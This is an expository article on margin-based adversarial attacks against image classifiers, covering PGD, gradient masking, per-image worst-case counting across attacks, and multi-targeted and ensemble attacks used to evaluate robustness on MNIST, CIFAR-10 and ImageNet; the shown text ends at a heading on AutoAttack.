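# Multi-targeted and ensemble versions of margin-based adversarial attacks

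## How attacks measure robustness, and how gradients can mislead them

An adversarial attack on an image classifier searches for a small change to a picture that makes the classifier answer wrongly. Researchers run such attacks mostly to test defences. If the classifier still answers correctly after a thorough search, that is some evidence that small changes do not fool it. Margin-based attacks try to push the score of a wrong class above the score of the right one. From 2019 on, researchers addressed failures of the plain margin-based attack in two ways. Multi-targeted attacks aim at each wrong class in turn, and ensemble attacks run several different attacks on the same picture and count a success if any of them works.

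### The search and its budget

A classifier is a neural network that takes an image $x$ and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each of $C$ classes. It predicts the class with the highest logit. A final softmax step turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, without changing their order. Most of the experiments use MNIST (handwritten digits, ten classes), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs, ten classes) or ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes).

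The attacker may replace $x$ with $x + \delta$ as long as $\delta$ stays within a perturbation budget $\epsilon$. The budget usually limits the $\ell_\infty$ norm of $\delta$, the largest change to any single pixel value. A common choice on CIFAR-10 is $\epsilon = 8/255$, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Such a limit only roughly captures whether two images look the same to a person. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that it matches real threats poorly but keep it because it is precise. Most of the attacks below are white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute its gradients.

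The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train them:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $L$ is a loss that grows as the classifier does worse on the true class $y$. Each step computes how $L$ changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that increases $L$. The method is called gradient descent even though it increases the loss. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ returns any pixel that has left the budget to within it. The search usually begins at a random point inside the budget. Because it can end at a poor local maximum, attackers often run it again from another random point, which is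 called a restart.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class. Untargeted attacks should be easier in principle, because every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but Carlini and colleagues point out that targeted attacks can work better in practice. Many untargeted attacks lower the model's confidence in the correct class, whereas targeted attacks raise its confidence in a wrong one, so the two optimize different objectives. Mądry and colleagues' results show a small difference of this kind. With 40 steps and a single run on their MNIST network, untargeted PGD left 93.2% of images correctly classified and a targeted version left 92.7%.

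### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

What a defender would like to know is the true robust accuracy, the share of images for which no allowed change works:

$$R(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \; \min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{the classifier is right on } x_n + \delta\right]$$

The minimum is taken over every point inside the budget, and it usually can't be computed for a large network. PGD checks only a few hundred of these points, or perhaps a few thousand. If one of them fools the classifier, the image is not robust, but if none does, the search may have missed one that would. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, which is much harder to get and often impossible in practice for the networks people want to use.

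The size of the error depends on the effort put into the attack. Mądry and colleagues attacked one MNIST network in the ways below, changing each pixel by at most $\epsilon = 0.3$ on a scale from 0 to 1. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size $\epsilon$.

| Attack on the same network | Gradient computations per image | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 1 | 95.6% |
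| PGD, 40 steps, 1 run | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 run | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 runs | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The network is the same in every row. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, later tuned ordinary PGD until it lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model to 88.21%.

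The error can be much larger than six or seven points. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) called the gap between true and measured risk "obscurity" and looked for defences where it was large. They used an attack that needs no gradients and instead estimates slopes by evaluating the network at pairs of nearby points. PixelDefend, which cleans an image with a generative model before classifying it, had 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a weak attack but below 10% under this one. The accuracy of a denoising defence on ImageNet likewise fell from 75% to zero.

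Mądry and colleagues had been more hopeful about PGD. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that PGD is a "universal" adversary among attacks that use only gradients, so a network that resists PGD should resist the others too. This was reasonable for the networks they had trained, but the clustering was in cross-entropy loss, and an attack that maximizes a different loss has a different loss surface to search.

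### Cross-entropy and the margin

PGD cannot climb "right or wrong" directly, because that quantity is flat almost everywhere and its gradient is zero. It needs a smooth stand-in. Two are common:

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log p_y = \log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{z_i}\Big) - z_y \qquad\qquad L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$$

The first is cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. The second is the margin loss, which is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Cross-entropy does not always distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If $p_y = 0.4$, it is about 0.92 whether the most likely other class has probability 0.3 (right answer) or 0.5 (wrong answer).

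The two are still close relatives. Taking $z_y$ inside the logarithm gives

$$L_{\text{CE}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{z_i - z_y}\Big)$$

If $m$ is the margin loss, the largest of the $C-1$ terms in the sum is $e^m$, so cross-entropy lies between $\log(1 + e^m)$ and $\log(1 + (C-1)e^m)$. It is a softened margin to which every wrong class contributes, whereas the margin loss uses only the highest-scoring wrong class.

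The difference that matters to an attacker is in the gradients:

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \nabla z_i - (1 - p_y)\nabla z_y \qquad\qquad \nabla L_{\text{margin}} = \nabla z_{\max} - \nabla z_y$$

where $z_{\max}$ is the highest wrong-class logit. Every term of the cross-entropy gradient carries a factor that shrinks towards zero as the network grows confident. Suppose someone multiplies all the logits of a network by 100. No decision changes. But a lead of 5 for the right class becomes a lead of 500, and the runner-up's probability becomes about $e^{-500}$, or $10^{-217}$. A 32-bit number cannot hold anything much below $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero, the gradient comes out as zero, and PGD stays where it started. The margin gradient merely grows a hundredfold, and the sign function throws that factor away.

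This is close to what happened with defensive distillation, a defence that seemed to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It trains a network with its logits divided by a "temperature" $T$ and then removes the division, which leaves the logits roughly $T$ times larger than usual. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, broke the defence on MNIST by shrinking the inputs to softmax again and making two other minor changes to the attack. The modified attack reached its chosen wrong class on 96.4% of images. In a longer paper released a month later, they found that at $T = 100$ the absolute values of the logits summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network.

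That longer paper, Carlini and Wagner (2016), *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also made logit differences a standard attack loss. Their attack looks for the smallest change to an input that makes the classifier output a chosen class $t$. It minimises the size of the change plus a constant $c$ times a function that is zero or negative exactly when the classifier outputs $t$. They tested seven candidate functions on 1,000 cases each and found that the most effective was $\max(\max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t,\, 0)$, which is based on a difference of logits. Reversing this difference for the untargeted case gives the margin loss.

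Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven, but their results are a bit more mixed. With their preferred way of keeping pixels in range, cross-entropy succeeded every time, though it needed changes about a quarter larger than the logit difference did. Two functions built on differences of *probabilities* failed on more than half of randomly chosen targets. They attribute cross-entropy's weakness to how its gradient varies. On a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, the target's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-curve that is nearly flat at the start and steep near the end. They measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ around the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial one. A constant $c$ large enough to get the search moving is therefore about a million times too large by the end.

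PGD has no constant $c$, so the argument only partly applies to it, and the evidence for the margin loss under PGD is more mixed. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, the margin loss did slightly worse than cross-entropy, leaving 94.0% accuracy against 93.2% after the same 40 steps. Gowal and colleagues found the two about equal on most models, with the margin loss sometimes a little better. The gap was larger in Croce and Hein's *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), which tested both losses on 43 published defences. PGD with momentum left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss. One explanation consistent with these findings is that the choice of loss matters little on most networks but a great deal on a minority where cross-entropy gradients vanish. On one CIFAR-10 model that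 Croce and Hein tested, the gradient was zero at almost every pixel, and PGD had almost no effect until they divided the logits by a constant.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Vanishing cross-entropy gradients are one example of gradient masking, which is any property of a model that makes its gradients a poor guide to adversarial examples that do exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied masking caused by the design of a defence. They called this obfuscated gradients and identified three kinds, with a counter-attack for each.

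*Shattered gradients* arise when a defence contains an operation with no usable derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding on the forward pass and used the derivative of a smooth approximation on the backward pass. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the 50% measured by the encoding's designers to 0%. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training (training on attacked images), accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

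*Stochastic gradients* come from defences that make random choices each time they run. One such defence drops neurons at random, so a gradient from a single run reflects only one random selection of neurons. Averaging ten gradients at every step and fixing a numerical instability reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031.

*Vanishing or exploding gradients* are typical of defences that repeatedly feed the output of one network evaluation into the next. Such a defence behaves like an extremely deep network, so the gradient can become vanishingly small or extremely large during backpropagation. PixelDefend is one such defence. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy under attack to 9% by approximating its gradient. Uesato and colleagues had already reached a similar figure by a different method.

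"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce their accuracy below what their designers had claimed.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that gradients are misleading an attack:

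1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. The iterative attack is probably stuck at a local maximum of its loss.
2. Black-box attacks, which do not use the model's gradients, do better than white-box attacks, which have strictly more information.
3. Attacks with an unlimited budget fall short of 100% success, although an unlimited attacker can paint over the whole picture.
4. Random sampling inside the budget, with 100,000 tries or more, finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
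5. A larger budget does not bring more success, although it contains every point of the smaller one.

In each case, an attacker with more power has done worse than one with less, which must be due to the search, not the classifier. Thermometer encoding showed the second sign before anyone had broken it. Its designers reported 80% accuracy against their white-box attack, but 67% against adversarial images transferred from a different model.

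These tests are still used because misleading gradients still occur. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examines classifiers for marks on ballot papers. It reports zero gradients in two networks, which it traces to the limits of floating-point numbers, and the fifth sign in another. *Keep It Real* (2025) adds a cruder check for a defence that compresses images before classification, replacing the defence's gradient with random noise. This made little difference to the attack, so the real gradient had been of very little use to the attacker. *Fluently Lying* (2026) applies the second sign in reverse. White-box attacks on an object detector worked and transferred ones had no effect, which the paper takes as evidence against masking.

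A warning sign is good evidence of masking, but the absence of warning signs is weaker evidence that a model is free of it. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that their list of signs may not cover every case. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a form of masking that the usual tests do not detect, in which one term of the loss dominates the other. Carlini and colleagues include most of the signs in their checklist, but they also insist that evaluators design an attack for the particular defence.

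### Counting over several attacks

If any single attack may be blind on a given image, the natural response is to run several. That raises the question of how to add up the results. The usual practice had been to report each attack's accuracy and take the lowest. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, argued for taking the worst case image by image, a procedure he called attack bundling and which Athalye and colleagues had also recommended. An image counts as robust only if it survives every run of every attack:

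$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \; \min_{a \in A} \; s_a(x_n)$$

where $A$ is the set of attacks and $s_a(x_n)$ is 1 if the classifier is still right after attack $a$ and 0 if it is not. The order of the two operations matters, as ten images and two attacks are enough to show.

| | Images still classified correctly | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% |
| Attack B | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 50% |
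| A and B together | 3, 4, 5 | 30% |

Reporting only the better attack's result gives a robust accuracy of 50%. But the two attacks together fool the classifier on seven of the ten images, so the tightest upper bound they support is 30%. If the same five images had survived both attacks, the second attack would have added nothing. If no image had survived both, the joint figure would have been zero. Goodfellow's extreme case has $n$ attacks and $n$ images, with each attack fooling the classifier on a different image. As $n$ grows, the error rate under each attack approaches zero, while the joint error rate stays at 100%.

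The gain from combining attacks depends on how often they succeed on different inputs, which varies widely in practice. Croce and Hein ran four attacks on each defence. On one CIFAR-10 model, the two strongest attacks reduced accuracy to 33.61% and 31.19%, and all four together reduced it to 29.35%. On another, the best single attack reduced accuracy to 59.54%, and all four together reduced it to 59.53%.

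The rule assumes that the attacker can try every attack before committing to one image, which is natural in the white-box setting but may not hold elsewhere. If the classifier behaves randomly, a success picked from many tries may be luck, so Goodfellow suggests choosing the attack that does best on average over repeated calls. $\hat{R}$ is also still an average over images, and as *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) notes, a robust accuracy of 90% gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack.

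The same rule applies to restarts. Twenty restarts of PGD are twenty attacks that differ only in their starting points, and the evaluator takes the worst result for each image. Adding a run to the set can only lower $\hat{R}$ or leave it unchanged. A combination is therefore at least as strong as its strongest member by construction, even if the extra members are random noise, so beating its own components doesn't show that a new combination is good.

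A fair comparison gives each attack the same amount of computation. An attack that spends 100 steps on each of nine wrong classes uses 900 gradient computations per image, so it should be compared with nine restarts of an ordinary 100-step attack. In the MNIST table above, going from one 40-step run to twenty lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4% without changing the loss function. Someone who compared a twenty-run ensemble with a single run of PGD could therefore attribute those 2.8 points to the ensemble's variety when repetition alone would have produced them. Gowal and colleagues accordingly divide a fixed number of restarts among the target classes when they compare their attack with ordinary PGD.

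Equal computation is a rule for comparing attacks. It does not limit how much computation an evaluator can use to test a defence, since a real attacker can run attacks for longer. Testing also tends to take less computation than the nominal amount, because an evaluator can drop an image as soon as any run fools the classifier. On a weak defence, the first attack may leave few images for the others.

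## 2019: Attacking every wrong class in turn

A restart gives PGD a new starting point but leaves the loss unchanged, so if the loss steers the search the wrong way, a restart may not help. MultiTargeted, which Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2019, changes the loss at each restart too. Each run picks one wrong class $t$ and maximizes the targeted margin loss:

$$L_t = z_t - z_y$$

This loss does not depend on the other wrong classes. The attack as a whole is still untargeted, because it also succeeds if the model predicts a wrong class other than $t$.

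### The procedure

For a classifier with $C$ classes, the attack on one image runs as follows:

1. List the $C-1$ wrong classes and take the first as the target $t$.
2. Choose a random point inside the budget and run $K$ steps of PGD on $z_t - z_y$.
3. Stop as soon as the classifier gives any wrong answer.
4. Otherwise take the next class and a new random point. After the last class, return to the first, and continue until the restarts run out.

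With ten classes, 180 restarts come to 20 for each of the nine targets. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes the method as dividing one iteration budget into equal runs. If the attacker can reach only one of the nine wrong classes, eight of every nine runs aim at a class it cannot reach. In that case, MultiTargeted does better than an untargeted attack only if a run aimed at the reachable class is much more likely to succeed than an untargeted run.

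On ImageNet, with 999 wrong classes, a single pass of 200 steps per class would take about 200,000 gradient computations per image. To reduce this number, Gowal and colleagues target only the $T$ wrong classes with the highest logits.

The basic idea predates Gowal and colleagues' work. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner reported a "best case" for their targeted attack by attacking every wrong class and keeping the easiest. On ImageNet they sampled 100 targets to save time. They did not have a fixed budget of restarts to divide among the targets. Mądry and colleagues' *MNIST challenge* (2017), a public leaderboard for attacks on their MNIST network, has a May 2018 entry that maximizes a logit difference for an "optimally chosen target label". *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) had also already used a multi-targeted attack to test defences, and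 three of its authors were on Gowal's team. Gowal and colleagues added a comparison with ordinary PGD at equal computation and an explanation of when targeting should help.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the input is a single number, the true class is 0, and the attacker may change the input by any $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$. The two wrong classes have logit differences

$$z_1 - z_0 = -0.6 + 0.5\delta \qquad\qquad z_2 - z_0 = -0.6 - \delta$$

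| | $\delta = -1$ | $\delta = 0$ | $\delta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1 - z_0$ | −1.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| $z_2 - z_0$ | 0.4 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| Margin loss (the larger of the two) | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

The margin loss is positive only when $\delta$ is below $-0.6$, so the attack must end in that range to succeed. No perturbation within the budget gives class 1 the highest logit.

The margin loss has its minimum at $\delta = 0$ and rises on both sides. When PGD starts to the right of zero, class 1 is the runner-up and its logit difference increases with $\delta$, so PGD climbs to $\delta = 1$ and stops there with a margin of $-0.1$, where the classifier is still correct. When PGD starts to the left of zero, it climbs to $\delta = -1$ and succeeds. Half of all random starts succeed, so at least one of two restarts succeeds with probability $1 - 0.5^2 = 75\%$.

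MultiTargeted also makes two runs. The run aimed at class 1 ends at $\delta = 1$ and fails. The run aimed at class 2 has a loss that increases everywhere as $\delta$ decreases, so it reaches $\delta = -1$ and succeeds from any starting point.

Cross-entropy does better than the margin loss here but can fail in the same way. The steeper slope of class 2 shifts the bottom of the cross-entropy valley to $\delta = \tfrac{2}{3}\ln 2 \approx 0.46$. About 73% of starts then move left, so two restarts succeed about 93% of the time.

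Restarts can be much less effective than this. Gowal and colleagues draw a second case in which class 2 is the runner-up only in a narrow strip at the edge of the budget. Two restarts of ordinary PGD succeed 25% of the time there, so a single start succeeds about 13% of the time. An attacker would need more than thirty restarts to be 99% sure of success, while MultiTargeted still needs two.

### Why the attack cannot miss on a linear model

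Gowal and colleagues prove that this also holds in higher dimensions. Suppose that the logits are linear functions of the input everywhere inside the budget, $f(x) = Wx + b$, and that the set of allowed inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget is convex. MultiTargeted then finds the worst allowed input within $C - 1$ restarts, provided that each run takes enough steps to converge. The result doesn't depend on how the network behaves outside the budget.

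The proof rests on the order of two maximizations:

$$\max_{x'} \; \max_{t \ne y} \; (z_t - z_y) \;=\; \max_{t \ne y} \; \max_{x'} \; (z_t - z_y)$$

The two sides are always equal, but they correspond to different searches. Ordinary PGD follows the left side, climbing at each point on the wrong class that is best there. The function it climbs is a maximum of several linear functions, so it is convex and can have several peaks at the edge of the budget, as in the valley above. MultiTargeted follows the right side. It fixes a class first and climbs a single linear function, and every local maximum of a linear function on a convex set is global. It then repeats this for every class, which covers the outer maximization.

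For an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, the highest value that $z_t - z_y$ can reach is its value at the original image plus $\epsilon \lVert w_t - w_y \rVert_1$, where $w_t$ is the row of $W$ for class $t$. The attacker reaches it by moving each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of $w_t - w_y$. Limits on valid pixel values change the formula but not the argument. On a linear model, one large step per class would therefore be enough, and failure on every class would prove that the image is robust. The theorem is relevant to deep networks only to the extent that they behave like linear models.

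Gowal and colleagues measured how often ordinary PGD fails on linear models by generating a million random ones. They drew every weight and bias uniformly from between $-1$ and $1$, set the input to zero, allowed changes of up to 1, and treated the class with the highest bias as the true one. With three classes and two restarts, ordinary PGD found a misclassified input in 96.16% of the cases where one existed, while MultiTargeted found one in all of them.

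That average combines two situations. Ordinary PGD always succeeded when the attacker could reach both wrong classes, but only 92.39% of the time when just one was within reach. With more classes, too, ordinary PGD did worse when the attacker could reach fewer of them. Gowal and colleagues point out that good classifiers typically have few reachable wrong classes. If this carries over to real networks, ordinary PGD would overestimate the robustness of the better defences most.

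### Results at equal computation

The main comparison used two networks from Mądry and colleagues and one trained with TRADES, a 2019 method from Zhang, Yu and colleagues that penalizes a network for changing its prediction when an attack changes the image. Each run took 1,000 steps. On MNIST, ordinary PGD had 1,800 restarts and MultiTargeted had 200 for each of the nine wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, PGD had 180 restarts and MultiTargeted had 20 per wrong class.

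| Network | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted | PGD+MT | Worst case over all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues, $\epsilon = 8/255$ | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% | 44.03% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, $\epsilon = 0.031$ | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.07% | 53.05% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.36% | 88.18% |

On the two CIFAR-10 networks, MultiTargeted fooled the classifier on 46 and 63 more images out of 10,000. These gains are small, but the comparison, if anything, favored ordinary PGD. Gowal and colleagues tuned PGD by grid search and reported its best variant for each model, but used one fixed setting for MultiTargeted. That setting used the Adam optimizer, which adapts its steps to earlier gradients, with a step size that fell from 0.1 to 0.001 during the run.

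On the TRADES network, tuning and added restarts mattered more than the targets. A 1,000-step attack with fixed sign steps had left the network with 56.43% accuracy on the TRADES leaderboard. Well-tuned PGD with 180 restarts lowered that by 2.7 points, and switching to the multi-targeted loss lowered it by another 0.6.

PGD+MT adds the plain margin loss to MultiTargeted's rotation of targeted losses, because each kind of loss sometimes works where the other fails. On a ten-class problem it cycles through nine targeted losses and then the margin loss, which takes about 11% more computation than MultiTargeted. The combination succeeded on two more images for one CIFAR-10 network, none for the other and seven on MNIST. Gowal and colleagues concluded that it offered little beyond what a few additional restarts would.

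On MNIST the ranking was reversed, with ordinary PGD fooling the network on 22 more images than MultiTargeted. The combined attack, PGD+MT, fell between them. The 88.36% listed under MultiTargeted's name on the MNIST leaderboard belongs to PGD+MT. That result took first place in August 2019, ahead of an attack at 88.42%, although ordinary PGD had done better than both in the same paper.

PGD+MT also led on the other two leaderboards, where the best earlier results had been 44.51% and 53.44%. Later attacks overtook it slightly. By August 2021 the best MNIST entry was 88.00%, and by December 2020 the best on the TRADES network was 52.92%, 15 images below MultiTargeted's 53.07%. Evaluators have continued to use the attack alongside others. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, lists one CIFAR-10 network at 66.56% instead of the 66.58% from its own test, because the network's original evaluation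 combined MultiTargeted with AutoAttack, the standard ensemble from 2020.

The ImageNet comparison tested three networks on 1,000 images with a budget of $16/255$. MultiTargeted was stronger than ordinary PGD on all three when it aimed at two or more classes. Two of the networks were an ordinary ResNet-152 and a version with added "denoise" blocks, meant to clean up its internal features. The denoising version looked more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the attacker could reach fewer classes in the denoising network, the situation where ordinary PGD did worst on random linear models. They add that this does not necessarily contradict the findings of the network's designers, who had measured resistance to attacks on randomly chosen targets.

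### Where the linear account holds and where it fails

The theorem requires a convex set of allowed inputs. Gowal and colleagues constructed examples with a non-convex set, using two input dimensions, three classes and a linear classifier. In one, ordinary PGD reaches the worst point from more starting positions than MultiTargeted does. In another, which differs only by a slight shift of the input, MultiTargeted does better. A search that climbs a single linear function can get stuck in a corner of such a set. The margin loss changes direction when the runner-up class changes, which may lead the search around the corner or into it.

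These examples are relevant even though real budgets are convex, because a deep network bends the allowed set as it processes it. If the last layer is linear, the shape that matters is that of the set reaching it, which can be far from convex even when the attacker started with a simple box. A linear map keeps the set convex, so how well MultiTargeted should work depends on how close the network is to linear inside the budget.

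To test this, Gowal and colleagues computed the gradients of the logits at a hundred random points within the perturbation budget around each of ten test images. They arranged the gradients into matrices and computed the singular values, which indicate how many independent directions the gradients take. If a logit is exactly linear, its gradient is the same everywhere, so only one singular value is nonzero. A slower decline in the singular values indicates a less linear network.

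The CIFAR-10 networks were more nearly linear than the MNIST ones, which fits the results above. Among three MNIST networks, the smallest was the most linear, and it was also the only one on which MultiTargeted won at equal computation:

| MNIST network | Ordinary PGD, 180 restarts | MultiTargeted, 20 restarts per class | MultiTargeted, 180 restarts per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
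| Gowal and colleagues', similar size | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| Gowal and colleagues', small | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

MultiTargeted roughly caught up on the two larger networks when given nine times the computation (last column). On these networks, the number of attempts seems to matter more than the choice of loss, because each attempt can end at a poor local maximum whatever its target. The table supports the linear account but doesn't settle it, since it covers only three networks and the small one was also much less robust than the others.

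Qin and colleagues provide a reason why adversarially trained networks might be close to linear. They measured the largest gap inside the budget between the cross-entropy loss and its straight-line approximation,

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \left| L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^{\top} \nabla_x L(x) \right|$$

on CIFAR-10 networks during adversarial training. When the training attack took only one or two PGD steps, the gap was around 10. With four or more steps it fell to around 0.1. A likely explanation is that a network can defeat a one-step attack by bending its loss surface so that the first gradient is misleading, and this stops working when the attack can correct its course.

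Local linearity regularization (LLR) turns the measure into a defence by adding $\gamma$ to the training loss. A CIFAR-10 network trained with LLR had 52.99% accuracy under an untargeted margin attack and 51.13% under the multi-targeted one. With ordinary adversarial training, accuracy fell further, from 53.96% to 48.79%. These results seem at first to count against the linear account. If multi-targeted attacks do best on linear networks, one might expect the network trained for linearity to lose the most.

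The two findings, however, concern different kinds of linearity. In the one-dimensional example, both logit differences were perfectly straight, and the attack failed because of the bend where one overtook the other. Such a bend also curves the cross-entropy loss, so when that loss is nearly straight, an untargeted attack is less likely to climb the wrong side. Targeting should therefore help most where the logits are nearly linear but the loss that combines them is not. Qin and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also describe their untargeted attack as "strong" and the multi-targeted one as "very strong", so greater effort may account for part of the drops.

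Adversarial training was about one point ahead of LLR under the untargeted attack but more than two points behind it under the multi-targeted one. The choice of attack mattered less in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), which repeated its experiments with 20 multi-targeted steps per class on data sets that included MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. Accuracy was slightly lower than under PGD for every training method, but the paper's conclusions about the methods stayed the same.

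More recent robust networks also look roughly linear at this scale. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much the gradient changes between an image and points up to the edge of the budget. It hardly changed in random directions, but in adversarial directions the small changes at each step added up. The logits also followed straight lines less closely on an image that AutoAttack had failed to break. They conjecture that networks are less linear around the images that are hardest to attack. If so, the theorem is a weaker guide on the images where a better attack would be most useful.

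### Why ordinary restarts stop helping

On all four CIFAR-10 networks that Gowal and colleagues studied in more detail, adding restarts to ordinary PGD barely lowered accuracy. MultiTargeted with one restart per class did better than ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts. The researchers took this as a sign that some images resemble the narrow-strip case, in which very few random starts lead to the right class.

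Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, found a more specific cause, which is that random starts differ in their pixels but hardly at all in their logits. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, the logit vectors of two random starts were only 0.38 apart on average. In one dimension, a random start often lands on the other side of the valley, but in an image with 3,072 colour values the random changes largely cancel out, so most restarts probably begin with the same runner-up class and climb the same side.

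To fix this, they varied the starting points and left the loss untargeted. Before each run, they drew a random weight between $-1$ and $1$ for every class and took two gradient steps to increase the weighted sum of the logits. PGD then started from the resulting point. This raised the average distance between starting points to 6.41. With 20 restarts each and the same total number of steps, the new initialization reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 46.06% to 44.45%. On their MNIST network, where targeting had not helped either, accuracy fell only from 90.31% to 90.21%.

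After some tuning, the method reached 44.00% on the CIFAR-10 network with 3,000 gradient computations per image, while PGD+MT had used 200,000 to reach 44.03%. This comparison overstates the difference in efficiency, because Gowal and colleagues had run their attack well past the point where more steps and restarts helped much. Still, an attack with no targets matched the multi-targeted result. Much of the benefit of targeting seems to come from making the search cover different parts of the output space, which varied starting points can also do.

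*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, April 2026) reports a similar result for Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, on current robust networks. On one CIFAR-10 network, a single untargeted run left 68.23% accuracy and took 276 seconds. Runs against several targets, using a rescaled form of the targeted margin loss, left 67.29% and took 1,938 seconds. An untargeted attack that began with cross-entropy and a few steps based on the tenth-ranked class left 67.44% and took 275 seconds. The targeted attack was the strongest, but the better start closed most of the gap without taking more time.

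### Which classes to target

The top-$T$ shortcut assumes that the wrong classes with the highest logits are the easiest to reach. The shortcut worked well for Gowal and colleagues on CIFAR-10, where MultiTargeted with only two targets clearly beat ordinary PGD on every network except Mądry and colleagues', one of the four tested. The assumption is riskier with hundreds of classes, because the shortcut leaves most of them out.

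How hard a wrong class is to reach depends on both its logit gap and how quickly that gap closes as the input changes. In the one-dimensional example, both wrong classes trail the true one by 0.6 at $\delta = 0$, so the logits alone don't show which is easier to reach. But class 2 gains on the true class at a rate of 1 per unit of change, and class 1 at only 0.5. Class 2 therefore overtakes the true class after a change of 0.6, while class 1 would need a change of 1.2, which is outside the budget.

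Melamed and colleagues prove the general version for linear classifiers. The class that an attacker can reach with the smallest change, measured in the $\ell_2$ norm (ordinary Euclidean distance), is the one that minimizes

$$\frac{z_y - z_t}{\lVert \nabla z_t - \nabla z_y \rVert_2}$$

MALT scores each wrong class with a ratio whose numerator can be read as a distance and whose denominator can be read as a speed. It calculates this score for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, then runs a targeted attack on each of the nine with the best scores. On two ImageNet images, the classes that finally worked had the 18th- and 52nd-highest logits, so an attack that targeted only the nine classes with the highest logits would have missed them.

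Such images turned out to be rare. Melamed and colleagues compared MALT with AutoAttack, whose targeted attacks aim at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, on nine robust networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. MALT lowered accuracy by 0 to 0.07 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. On the ImageNet networks, the difference was at most three images out of 5,000. Scoring all the classes instead of the top 100 did not change the result on the one ImageNet network where this was tested.

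## 2020: AutoAttack joins four unlike attacks

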